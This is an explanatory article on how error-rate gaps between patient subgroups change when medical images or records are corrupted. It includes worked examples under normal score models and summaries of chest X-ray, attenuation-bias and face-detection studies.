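# Subgroup fairness under input perturbation: how error-rate gaps between groups change when medical data are corrupted

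## Error-rate gaps and corrupted inputs: the basic terms

Subgroup fairness in medical prediction concerns whether a model makes errors at similar rates in different groups of patients. A subgroup is a set of patients who share one or more demographic attributes, such as sex, age band or recorded race. An audit compares error rates across subgroups on a fixed test set. The images and records that the model receives afterwards may be blurred, incomplete or produced by a different machine, so the differences in error rates between subgroups may change.

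A model that flags possible disease in chest X-rays might find 84% of the sick patients in group A and 69% of those in group B. If the clinic then starts sending darker, noisier images, the model will probably do worse overall, but the 15-point gap could grow, shrink or stay the same. A smaller gap would not necessarily mean that the model serves group B better.

### Counting the errors

The model outputs a numerical score that rises with the estimated chance of disease. A threshold turns this score into a decision by flagging patients who score above it.

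| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 200 | 100 |
| Sick and flagged | 168 | 69 |
| Sick and missed | 32 | 31 |
| Healthy patients | 800 | 400 |
| Healthy but flagged | 128 | 64 |
| True-positive rate | 84% | 69% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 16% |

The true-positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity, is the share of sick patients whom the model flags, which is 168 of 200 (84%) in group A and 69 of 100 (69%) in group B. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy patients whom the model flags, and equals one minus specificity. Some papers report the false-negative rate (FNR), which is one minus the TPR, or 16% in group A and 31% in group B. A gap is the signed difference in one of these rates between two subgroups. Subtracting group B's rate from group A's gives a TPR gap of +15 percentage points and an FPR gap of zero.

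Error rates, and the gaps in them between groups, depend on the decision threshold. A common choice is the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is TPR minus FPR, on a validation set of patients held back from training. *Neuron Incidence Redistribution for Fairness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) chooses its threshold this way and keeps it fixed for the test. In *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations*, Alberola, Copado and colleagues (2026) instead maximise balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is equivalent because balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2. They warn against the default threshold of 0.5, which can leave many true cases of a rare disease unflagged. A threshold chosen on clean images stays the same when the images get darker, so any patients whose scores cross it change the error rates.

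The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random sick patient scores higher than a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. We cannot compute the true AUC from the table because it records only flags, not scores. If we treat the flag as a two-valued score and count ties as half, the AUC is 0.84 for group A and about 0.77 for group B.

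A model is calibrated if its scores match the observed rates of disease, so that about 30% of patients who score 0.3 are sick. In group A, 57% of the 296 flagged patients are sick, and in group B, 52% of the 133 flagged patients are. In a model calibrated within each group, the average score of each group's flagged patients would match these rates.

### Equalized odds and how to summarise a gap

The two standard criteria for comparing error rates come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, whose worked case was credit scoring. Equalized odds requires that, among people with the same true outcome, the decision does not depend on the group:

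P(flagged | sick, group A) = P(flagged | sick, group B)

P(flagged | healthy, group A) = P(flagged | healthy, group B)

Equal opportunity requires only one of the two conditions, normally equal TPRs. The X-ray model meets the condition on healthy patients (equal FPRs) but not the one on sick patients (equal TPRs), so it fails both equalized odds and equal opportunity.

Equalized odds conditions on the true outcome, so a perfect model always satisfies it. This was a large part of the criterion's appeal to Hardt and colleagues. Demographic parity, an older criterion, requires only that the model flag the same share of each group, so a perfect model would fail it if one group really had more disease.

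Calibration is a separate requirement from equal error rates, and the two can conflict. Hardt and colleagues cite a proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that a score calibrated within each group does not, in general, satisfy equalized odds. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same conflict in practice in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Among their chest X-ray models, those with smaller error-rate gaps between age groups tended to have larger calibration gaps (correlation −0.85). Alberola and colleagues (2026) give this kind of incompatibility as a reason not to reduce an audit to a single number.

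Many papers still reduce equalized odds to a single number, usually in one of three ways. Fairlearn, an open-source library for measuring fairness, by default returns the larger of the TPR and FPR differences, which is 15 points in the example. It can instead return their average, 7.5 points. The third summary is a ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher. The TPR ratio is 69/84, or 0.82, and the FPR ratio is 1; Fairlearn reports the smaller. Perfect equality is 0 on the difference scales and 1 on the ratio scale. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average of the two ratios from 1, which gives 0.09 in the example. Readers need to know which summary a reported value uses, and which model looks fairer can depend on whether the summary is a difference or a ratio.

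Averaging can also hide gaps between groups if the differences keep their signs. In a discussion on GitHub, Fairlearn's developers noted that a similar measure in another toolkit, AI Fairness 360, averages differences this way. If group B's FPR rose to 31%, the group would have more false alarms as well as more missed disease, but the signed differences of +15 and −15 would average to zero.

### Missed illness and false alarms

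In medicine, the two error rates are kept separate because the errors cause different harms. A missed case may delay diagnosis or treatment, while a false alarm causes anxiety, unnecessary tests and wasted clinic time. Overall accuracy combines the two, and when most patients are healthy, it mainly reflects how well the model classifies healthy patients. The X-ray model correctly classifies 840 of 1,000 patients in group A (84%) and 405 of 500 in group B (81%). The groups therefore differ by only 3 points in accuracy, despite a 15-point gap in how often the model finds disease.

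AUC can hide just as much difference between groups. Kurian and colleagues describe subgroups with similar AUCs where, at one shared threshold, the model over-diagnoses one (high TPR and high FPR) and under-diagnoses another (both low). The model ranks patients about equally well within each group, but the under-diagnosed group's scores are lower overall. Clinicians don't base a patient's treatment on an AUC, and Yang and colleagues prefer FPR and FNR partly because these rates correspond to decisions about individuals.

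Many chest X-ray datasets include a "No Finding" label, which means that the image shows none of the listed diseases. This label reverses the usual meanings of "positive" and "negative". For a model that predicts it, a "positive" is a patient declared healthy, and the dangerous error is the false positive, because it sends a sick patient away. The 31 missed patients in group B are false negatives for the disease and false positives for "No Finding". The 15-point gap is the same size under either label, but its sign flips.

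The best-known finding in the area concerns how often networks wrongly declare patients healthy. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three public American collections and on all three combined, 707,626 images in total. They used the same threshold for every patient. In MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, the networks made this error more often for patients who were female, under 20, Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The error was often more common still among patients in two of these groups. In the collection from the US National Institutes of Health, it was instead most common among men and people over 80, although the estimate for the over-80s rested on only 37 images.

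Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also considered whether predictions for these groups were simply noisier. Noise in both directions should increase both missed disease and false alarms. They mostly found more missed disease but fewer false alarms, and concluded that the errors tended towards labelling patients "healthy".

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that a skew of this kind could have more than one source. In Stanford's CheXpert dataset, 9% of Black women over 40 are labelled "No Finding", compared with 21% of those under 40. A model that has learned the link between youth and health will give young women higher scores for "No Finding", which raises both correct and incorrect "No Finding" predictions. They also questioned the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. For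 "No Finding", the software's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) was as low as 0.76 against radiologists' own annotations. If doctors had under-diagnosed a group, the test labels would repeat the mistake, and a model that correctly detected the disease would be counted as wrong.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model trained on images and their reports without disease labels. On 666 CheXpert images with reference labels from radiologists, it detected three findings about as well as three board-certified radiologists or better, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94, yet its underdiagnosis gaps were larger than theirs. Because the reference labels came from radiologists, errors by report-reading software cannot explain these gaps, but differences between the patients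 still could. In 2026 Kurian and colleagues still measured substantial gaps for a conventionally trained network on MIMIC-CXR, with values of 0.34 for age, 0.32 for race and 0.11 for sex on a scale where 0 is equality.

Error-rate gaps between groups have kept appearing, but their cause is hard to determine. Equalized odds depends only on predictions, true outcomes and group membership, and Hardt and colleagues proved that different causal explanations can produce identical figures.

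### Four changes that are easy to confuse

The same difficulty arises when a gap changes between evaluations. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) classified the possible causes by which link has changed in the chain from a patient's anatomy to the image and the label. All of them are forms of distribution shift, meaning any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on.

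A clinic's patient mix may change to include older patients (population shift) or more disease (prevalence shift). Suppose group B now has 200 sick patients among its 500, and they resemble the earlier ones. The model would flag about 138 of them, so the TPR would stay at 69%. But the share of flagged patients who are sick would rise from 52% to 74%, and scores that were well calibrated would no longer be. If the new patients have milder disease, the TPR will fall too, even if the images are uncorrupted.

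The labels may change because two hospitals can apply different criteria to the same image, which Castro and colleagues call annotation shift. The model could then produce identical outputs at both sites but have different measured error rates. Re-annotating the images may be the only remedy. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) argue in *No Fair Lunch* that disparities in prevalence, disease presentation and annotation may be indistinguishable in a dataset but still need different remedies.

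An experimenter may also change only the stated demographic attribute. This tests for counterfactual fairness, which means that the model would give the same output for a case if the patient belonged to another group. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) rewrote 286 published radiology cases with eight combinations of race and sex and gave them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ten of 216 comparisons between races were statistically significant. Without correction for multiple testing, chance alone would produce about eleven, so the result is weak evidence of bias. A swap can show that a model reacts to the word "Black", but not whether the model misses more disease in Black patients when the scan is poor.

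Subgroup fairness under input perturbation concerns cases where the recorded input gets worse but the patient and the disease stay the same. A perturbation is any change to the input that leaves the patient's true condition unchanged. A corruption is a perturbation that degrades the input, such as noise, blur or missing values, and severity is how strong the corruption is. The closest term in Castro and colleagues' scheme is acquisition shift, which covers changes in scanner, resolution, contrast or protocol.

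Outside the laboratory, these changes tend to occur together. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* tested a model from Duke University on two other collections. Performance dropped, but all five of Castro and colleagues' types of shift were relevant, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of image quality. The share of malignant cases, for example, was 36 of 78 at Duke, 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in the third collection.

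A stress test avoids the problem by deliberately corrupting the test inputs, usually at several severities, and running the same model on the same patients each time. The patient mix and the labels stay fixed, so any change in the gap comes from the corruption, apart from any randomness the corruption introduces. The labels have to come from the clean data. Castro and colleagues point out that editing an image would not change a pathology result, but someone who labels images by eye might well have labelled a blurred version differently.

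Even a clear result from such a test should be read alongside each group's own rate. Suppose that noise cuts the X-ray model's TPR to 64% in group A and 60% in group B. The gap has fallen from 15 points to 4, but the model now misses 40 more sick patients in group A and 9 more in group B. Narrowing a gap by making results worse, with no benefit to anyone, is called levelling down.

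## How corruption moves error rates at a fixed threshold

A corruption changes a patient's flag only if it moves the score across the threshold, so how much a group's TPR changes depends on the share of its sick patients whose scores are close enough to cross. That share usually differs between groups, so a corruption that affects everyone's scores in the same way can still widen or narrow the gap. We can work out when each happens using a model with invented scores.

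### Two bell curves and a threshold

Suppose healthy patients' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and sick patients' scores follow another with a higher average. Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, traces this pair of curves to signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s from wartime methods for evaluating radar. One curve described trials without a signal and the other trials with one.

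Healthy patients have a mean score of 0 in both groups. Sick patients have a mean of 2.0 in group A and 1.5 in group B, perhaps because disease in group B tends to be milder. Every score distribution has a standard deviation (spread) of s = 1, and the threshold is t = 1. Scores can be negative because they are on an open-ended scale, like a network's raw output before conversion to a probability.

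To get the TPR, write a sick patient's score as the group's mean plus s × Z, where Z is a draw from the standard normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The score exceeds t when Z exceeds (t − mean)/s. Because the curve is symmetric, this is as likely as Z falling below (mean − t)/s. Hence

TPR = Φ((mean − t)/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of the standard normal curve that lies below z. Half the curve lies below 0, so Φ(0) = 0.5; Φ(1) is 0.841 and Φ(−1) is 0.159. The FPR has the same formula with the healthy mean in place of the sick one. Fong, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation*, use equivalent formulas to compare two groups.

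Group A's TPR is Φ(1) = 0.841 and group B's is Φ(0.5) = 0.691, a gap of 0.150. The FPR is Φ(−1) = 0.159 in both groups. These are the rates of the X-ray model in the earlier example, so the same patient counts apply, with 200 sick and 800 healthy patients in group A and 100 sick and 400 healthy patients in group B.

The AUC comes from the difference between a random sick patient's score and a random healthy patient's score. That difference is also normal. Its mean is the distance between the two curves' means, and its variance is the sum of their variances:

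AUC = Φ((sick mean − healthy mean)/√(s² + s²))

This gives 0.921 for group A and 0.856 for group B. The flags alone gave lower values, 0.84 and 0.77, because a flag discards the ranking of patients on the same side of the threshold. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) inverts the formula to define the distance between the two means, in standard deviations, as √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A published AUC of 0.856 therefore implies a distance of 1.5, but it does not determine where the threshold sits between the curves.

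### Four corruptions

Each corruption below treats both groups, and healthy and sick patients, identically. The threshold stays at 1.

| Corruption | TPR, A | TPR, B | TPR gap | FPR, both groups | AUC, A | AUC, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.150 | 0.159 | 0.921 | 0.856 |
| Scores fall by 1 | 0.500 | 0.309 | 0.191 | 0.023 | 0.921 | 0.856 |
| Scores rise by 1 | 0.977 | 0.933 | 0.044 | 0.500 | 0.921 | 0.856 |
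| Spread doubles | 0.691 | 0.599 | 0.093 | 0.309 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| Scores fall by 3 | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.921 | 0.856 |

When scores fall by 1, the model misses 100 of group A's 200 sick patients, up from 32, and 69 of group B's 100, up from 31. The gap between the groups' miss rates widens to 0.191. False alarms almost disappear, so a clinic that tracks only false alarms might think the model has improved.

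When scores rise by 1, the TPR gap shrinks to 0.044 and the model finds more sick patients in both groups. It also flags 600 healthy patients across the two groups instead of 192, which is half of all healthy patients. An auditor who looked only at equal opportunity (equal TPRs) would record a large gain in fairness.

Doubling the spread also narrows the gap, but it does so by levelling down, leaving both groups worse off. The model misses 62 sick patients in group A and 40 in group B, and false alarms nearly double. A fall of 3 is the extreme case, with a gap of less than 2 points because the model misses nearly every sick patient.

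The AUC stays the same in all three shifts. Adding a constant to every score leaves the patients in the same order, and in the formula the constant cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. The scores do not have to be normally distributed for this to hold. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (Roberts, Hazan and colleagues, 2023) points out that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the whole ROC curve (the plot of TPR against FPR across all thresholds) unchanged, even if TPR and FPR at a fixed threshold change a lot.

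Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.73 would double the spread, since variances add (1 + 3 = 4, whose square root is 2), and would lower the AUC by reordering patients. Multiplying every score by 2 would also double the spread, but it would double the means as well and keep the order. The TPRs would then be 0.933 and 0.841 and the FPR 0.309. The gap of 0.092 is almost the same as with noise and the FPR is identical, so a reader cannot distinguish the two corruptions from the gap and the FPR alone. But the model finds far more of the sick patients after scaling than with noise, and both AUCs are unchanged.

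Shifts of this size do occur. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) set a breast-cancer model's threshold on mammograms from one manufacturer's scanner and applied it to three others. AUC was maintained, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed substantially. On one scanner, Youden's J (TPR minus FPR) was only 0.295. It rose to 0.651 after they mapped the new scores onto the original score distribution, which keeps patients in the same order. In the normal model, a loss that large corresponds to a shift of about one and a half standard deviations. On the other two scanners J hardly changed, because a shift near J's maximum mostly changes TPR and FPR by similar amounts. In a separate simulation, sharpening images from the original scanner, as a software update might,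 was enough to upset the balance. In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) likewise saw TPR and FPR move together when they altered chest X-rays, while AUC stayed mostly steady.

### Why the gap peaks and then vanishes

The TPR gap is Φ((2.0 − t)/s) − Φ((1.5 − t)/s), which is the area under the standard normal curve between those two points. In the clean data the points are 0.5 and 1. A shift in scores moves both points by the same amount, so the interval between them keeps its width and the gap changes only with the height of the curve. If scores fall by 1, the interval moves to between −0.5 and 0, where the curve is higher, and the gap grows. If scores rise by 1, the interval moves to between 1.5 and 2, where the curve is lower, and the gap shrinks.

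The area is greatest when the strip is centred on 0, under the top of the bell, which happens when the threshold lies midway between the two sick-patient means. Lowering every score by 0.75 does this, because the means become 1.25 and 0.75 and the threshold is 1. The TPRs are then 0.599 and 0.401, and the gap is 0.197, the largest that any pure shift can produce here. The strip has almost no area when it is far out in either tail, where the model flags nearly everyone or nearly no one, so the gap is close to zero.

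More noise instead narrows the strip. Doubling the spread halves its width to a quarter of a unit, and no threshold can then give a gap above 0.10.

In a stress test that makes an image steadily darker, the gap could therefore widen and then narrow. If scores fall by 1.5, the gap returns to exactly its clean-data value of 0.150, but the TPRs are 0.309 for group A and 0.159 for group B. The model misses 138 of group A's 200 sick patients and 84 of group B's 100. Someone who tested only that severity and reported only the gap would conclude that the corruption had no effect on fairness.

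Whether such a change counts as a change in fairness is debatable. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that differences in error rates reflect the shapes of the groups' risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions. The shifts in the table partly fit that view, because the model ranks patients in each group exactly as well as before, and the gap changes only because the threshold now falls at a different point in each group's score distribution. But the clinic acts on the flags, so when scores drop by 1, 38 more sick patients in group B still go undetected.

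### When healthy scores differ too

The FPR gap stays at zero throughout the table because healthy patients have the same score distribution in both groups. Hardt and colleagues give the general rule that if scores satisfy equalized odds, meaning that their distribution among the sick and among the healthy is the same in every group, all groups have the same TPR and FPR at every threshold. Shifting every group's scores by the same amount then creates no gap. *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020) pursued a similar goal in training. One of its methods fits a normal curve to each group's raw scores and aims to make the curves coincide, so that fairness no longer depends on the threshold.

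In practice, one group's scores are often lower overall. Suppose a third group, C, has scores that are all 0.5 below group A's, for healthy and sick patients alike. Its AUC is 0.921, the same as group A's. Its TPR is 0.691, like group B's, but its FPR is only 0.067. Group A's TPR is therefore 0.150 higher than group C's, and its FPR is 0.092 higher.

| Corruption | TPR gap, A minus C | FPR gap, A minus C | Larger of the two | Average |
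|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.150 | 0.092 | 0.150 | 0.121 |
| Scores fall by 1 | 0.191 | 0.017 | 0.191 | 0.104 |
| Scores rise by 1 | 0.044 | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.118 |

When scores fall, the gap among sick patients widens because the threshold is closer to the middle of their curves, and the gap among healthy patients narrows because the threshold is further into the tail of theirs. Rising scores do the reverse. As a result, Fairlearn's default measure, the larger of the two gaps, rises from 0.150 to 0.191 in both cases, while the average of the two falls.

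*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) found much the same pattern in a single network on uncorrupted images. For fluid around the lungs in MIMIC-CXR, the TPR was 0.84 for White patients and 0.79 for Black patients, and the FPR was 0.22 and 0.15, respectively. The AUC was 0.89 for White patients and 0.91 for Black patients.

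In a much broader study, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (August 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models, one for each combination of nine public image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) and 13 findings. Each model used one threshold for all patients. At each of the two hospitals that recorded race, no model had a statistically significant difference in AUC between race groups, but the FPR differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. Differences in sensitivity were not significant at either hospital. The AUC results do not prove equality, because in MIMIC-CXR a typical model would have needed a difference of about 0.08 to reach significance even before correction for multiple testing.

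The ordering of the groups also suggests a shift. In MIMIC-CXR, one race group had both the lowest FPR and the lowest TPR in 60 of the 117 models, twice as many as expected by chance. Among patients under 40, the median FPR was 13% for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% for White patients, and the median TPRs were 50% and 70%. If these medians are treated as the rates of a single model, the normal formulas put the healthy and sick means 1.13 standard deviations apart for Hispanic or Latino patients and 1.11 for White patients. Patients are therefore almost equally easy to rank within each group, and a shift of about half a standard deviation accounts for the differences in both FPR and TPR. Group C was built with a shift of the same size.

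### An accounting identity for the gap

The strip explains the direction of a change when the scores are normal. A simpler piece of arithmetic holds for any scores and any corruption. Write each group's new TPR as its old TPR plus the change, and subtract:

new gap = (old TPR of A + change in A) − (old TPR of B + change in B)

= old gap + (change in A − change in B)

The gap widens in group A's favour when group A gains more or loses less than group B. For the four corruptions, starting from a gap of 0.150:

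| Corruption | Change in A | Change in B | Change in A minus change in B | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores fall by 1 | −0.341 | −0.383 | +0.042 | 0.191 |
| Scores rise by 1 | +0.136 | +0.242 | −0.106 | 0.044 |
| Spread doubles | −0.150 | −0.093 | −0.057 | 0.093 |
| Scores fall by 3 | −0.819 | −0.685 | −0.133 | 0.017 |

(Some rows are off by 0.001 because of rounding.)

With a fall of 1, group B loses about 4 points more than group A, so the gap grows by that amount. With a rise of 1, both groups gain, but group A gains less because its TPR was already close to 100%. In the last row, group A loses more because it started with a higher TPR. A TPR cannot fall below zero, so as corruption becomes severe enough to stop the model flagging anyone, each group's loss approaches its entire original TPR. The difference between the losses then approaches the original gap, and the remaining gap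 shrinks to zero. This holds even if the scores don't follow bell curves.

Each change in the identity is a net figure. When independent noise doubles the spread, about 21% of group A's sick patients fall below the threshold and 6% rise above it. In group B, about 20% fall below and 11% rise above. The share of patients newly missed is nearly the same in both groups. The gap narrows mainly because more of group B's sick patients were below the threshold to begin with, and noise lifts some of them over it. These random flags add to group B's TPR but don't reflect a better reading of the patients' images.

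The identity also holds for FPRs, provided the gap is calculated as a signed difference. If group A's TPR fell by 0.30 more than group B's, the gap would go from +0.150 to −0.150. An audit that reported absolute differences would show no change, even though the disadvantaged group had switched from B to A.

### Where the normal model fails

Real scores are rarely normally distributed. Fong and colleagues justify assuming normality by noting that the ROC curve and its AUC are robust to departures from it, but this robustness does not extend to the error rates at a fixed threshold. The ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the number of patients who cross a threshold after a shift depends on how many scores lie near it, and therefore on the actual shape of the distribution.

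With equal spreads, group A has the higher TPR at every threshold, so no common shift can reverse the gap. Score distributions with other shapes allow a reversal. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of fairness metrics for a New York City law on automated hiring, gives an example on a scale from 0 to 100. One group's scores cluster around 50, while the other group's scores form two humps around 20 and 80. A low threshold rejects only candidates from the two-humped group, and a high threshold selects only candidates from that group.

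The example concerns the share of people selected, but sick patients' scores could follow the same distributions if one group had a mixture of mild and severe disease. Suppose every hump has a standard deviation of 10. At a threshold of 35, the TPR is 0.93 in the single-humped group and 0.53 in the other, a gap of +0.40. If a corruption lowers all the scores by 30 points, the TPRs become 0.07 and 0.47, and the gap becomes −0.40. The gap can also reverse with ordinary bell curves if their spreads differ, because the group with the wider curve has a larger share of its patients in both tails.

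Real corruptions can change some patients' scores more than others, so they don't just add a constant. Blurring an image may lower one patient's score by 2 and leave another's alone. The size of the change may also depend on the original score, which makes it different from pure noise. Beam makes the related point that simple additions to scores may not describe well how classifiers improve in practice. If the changes have standard deviation τ and covariance c with the clean scores, the new variance is s² + τ² + 2c. Independent noise has c = 0 and always widens the curve. A corruption that pulls high scores down and low scores up has a negative c and can narrow the curve.

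*Do 3D CT Vision-language Models See the Nodule?* (2026) applies this kind of arithmetic to real models. The researchers inserted artificial abnormalities into CT scans and measured how much each scan's score changed. A small, uniform rise could appear in almost every pair of original and altered scans and still produce a low AUC, because scores varied so much between patients. The researchers estimated every quantity in their formula for normally distributed scores from the same data, so they present it as an explanation of their results, not an independent prediction. Bell curves fitted to an audit after the fact need the same caution.

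The assumption most likely to fail in medicine is that healthy and sick patients' scores move together. Noise can hide a small nodule, which lowers the scores of patients who have one, but barely change how a healthy lung looks. Roberts and colleagues propose testing this case by subtracting increasing amounts from the sick patients' scores alone and tracking the AUC. If sick patients' scores fall by 1 in the example and healthy patients' scores do not change, the TPRs are 0.500 and 0.309 and the gap is 0.191, exactly as under the harmless-looking uniform shift. But the FPR remains at 0.159, and the AUCs fall to 0.760 and 0.638, so the model has lost much of its ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones, particularly in group B.

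## Why the same corruption can harm one group more

In the examples so far, each corruption changed both groups' scores in the same way, but in practice it can change them differently. The same noise can affect one group more if the groups differ in the features that the model uses. One group's images may already be darker or blurrier. A corruption may also hide signs of disease but leave signs of the patient's age, sex or race, so that the score depends more on those traits.

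### Equal noise, unequal errors

In *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, Khani and Liang (2020) found that a model's errors differed between groups even when everyone's features had the same amount of noise. They assumed unlimited training data, correct outcomes, and the same true relationship between features and outcome in both groups.

Their model is a linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a diagnosis. Each person has a true feature z, such as the actual level of a substance in the blood, and an outcome y = βz + α. The model receives only a noisy reading, x = z + u, where the noise u averages zero and is unrelated to z. Fitting a line to the noisy readings by least squares gives a slope that is too shallow:

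fitted slope = β × (variance of z)/(variance of z + variance of u)

Statisticians call this attenuation bias. An unusually high reading is probably high partly by chance, so the best prediction is closer to the population average than the reading suggests. Pulling every prediction towards that average improves accuracy overall but causes a consistent error in any group whose own average is far from it.

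Khani and Liang measure this error with the residual, y minus the prediction, which is positive when the model underestimates. For a single feature, their Proposition 1 gives the difference between the two groups' average residuals:

residual discrepancy = |Λ × β × (mean of z in group 1 − mean of z in group 0)|

Here Λ is the paper's "noise-to-signal ratio", the variance of u divided by the sum of the variances of z and u. The discrepancy grows with the noise, the feature's importance and the distance between the groups' means.

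Suppose z has mean 1 and variance 0.5 in group 0, and mean 4 and variance 1 in group 1. Group 1 is twice as large, the noise has variance 1, and y = z. The population mean is then 3. The average variance within the groups is 5/6, and the distance between their means adds 2, so the total variance is 17/6. The fitted slope is 17/23, or 0.74, and Λ is 6/23. The residual discrepancy is 6/23 × 3 = 18/23, or about 0.78. (Khani and Liang use the same inputs but print a total variance of 8/3, which would be correct if group 0 were the larger group.)

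The model overestimates group 0 by 0.52 on average and underestimates group 1 by 0.26. The smaller group has the larger error because its mean is further from the population mean. If y were the severity of a disease, the sicker group would look healthier than it is.

This result applies to a model fitted to noisy data. A stress test instead uses a frozen model trained on clean data. The two cases give different errors in the same example:

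| Model | Average residual, group 0 | Average residual, group 1 | Mean squared error, group 0 | Mean squared error, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and used on clean readings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on clean readings, used on noisy ones | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Refitted to noisy readings | −0.52 | +0.26 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Refitted, with group membership as an input | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

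The frozen model passes the noise through to its predictions, but because the noise averages zero, the average residual stays at zero in both groups. Refitting reduces the squared error in both groups but makes the errors unequal. Equal average residuals under a frozen model also depend on the model being linear. A neural network's output can change by different amounts when noise raises or lowers an input, so noise that averages zero can still shift one group's average score.

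Two groups can have equal average residuals but different error rates. Suppose a person has the condition when y is above 3, and the frozen model flags anyone whose prediction is above 3. It makes no mistakes on clean readings. Noise leaves each group's average residual unchanged, but the TPR becomes 0.58 in group 0 and 0.84 in group 1, and the FPR becomes 0.05 and 0.32, respectively. The rates differ because most people in group 1 who have the condition are well above the cut-off, while those who don't have it are often just below. In group 0, only 0.2% of people have the condition, and most of them are barely above the cut-off. Refitting would not change any flags in this example, because the refitted line pivots around the population mean, which is also 3.

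In the last row of the table, the model also receives each person's group as an input. On clean readings, group membership would add nothing, so the model would give it no weight. With noise, the refitted model adds 1.64 to the prediction for anyone in group 1. This makes the average residual zero in both groups, but two people in different groups with the same true z now get different predictions. Khani and Liang's Proposition 2 shows that this weight grows with the noise whenever the groups' means differ, because the group average becomes more useful as the readings become less informative about each person.

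Khani and Liang then added noise to three real, non-medical datasets and refitted the model each time. The datasets covered crime rates in 1,994 US communities, the final grades of 20,798 law students and the final grades of 649 secondary-school pupils. The residual discrepancy grew with the noise in every comparison except between male and female law students, whose average grades were almost identical. The discrepancy in squared error grew between racial groups in the crime data. It grew between White and non-White law students only when the model was not given race. It did not grow between male and female students in either student dataset.

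The real relationships were not linear, so the pattern does not depend on every assumption of the theory. The same reasoning applies to incomplete records, because leaving out a feature is equivalent to adding infinite noise to it. In the worked example, a model refitted without z would predict 3 for everyone, and the residual discrepancy would equal the full distance between the groups' means.

### When one group's inputs are worse

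Noise may not be equal across groups, because sensors do not always work equally well for everyone. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, are a well-known medical example. Cameras have a similar problem, which research on faces has measured in detail.

In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) studied how brightness affects face recognition, which scores the similarity of two photographs. They scored pairs of photographs of the same woman and measured the distance between the score distributions for Caucasian and African American women. Selecting images so that the two groups had the same median facial brightness reduced this distance by up to 46.8%, and matching the whole distribution of pixel brightness reduced it by up to 57.6%. Average similarity scores rose in both groups, so the distance did not shrink because one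 group's scores fell.

Automatic quality checks may not solve the problem. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) found that most checks gave similar results across demographic groups in four datasets. The exceptions were average brightness and dynamic range (the spread between dark and light), which varied with skin tone. If a hospital rejected skin photographs that fell below a fixed brightness, it could exclude more patients with dark skin, and an audit of the remaining images would not include them.

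Poor data from one group can also affect the other. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) analyses decision thresholds chosen to satisfy a fairness constraint when only the disadvantaged group's features are measured with error. If the errors make that group's true positives look stronger than they are, the thresholds that equalise TPRs rise for both groups. Constraints on TPR, FPR and demographic parity are generally sensitive to such errors, unless the errors affect only people with one of the two outcomes.

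In other experiments, researchers degraded everyone's images in the same way. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested a network that detects people in photographs, using 1,000 images for each skin tone. Performance fell for every skin tone as the images got darker, and the network detected people with lighter skin more reliably and with greater confidence.

The largest early benchmarks covered face detection, the step that locates faces before any recognition. Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson tested systems from Amazon, Microsoft and Google on 66,662 photographs in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021). They applied 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, simulated weather and digital distortion, at five severities each, producing about five million images. They recorded an error whenever the number of detected faces differed from the number in the clean photograph.

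In the dataset with labels for skin type and lighting, the error rate was 9.7% for people with darker skin and 8.5% for those with lighter skin. Lighting mattered more, with error rates of 12.5% in dim scenes and 7.8% in bright ones. Older people had higher error rates in all four datasets. In the dataset with the most detailed age bands, the odds of an error were 31% higher for the oldest group than for the youngest.

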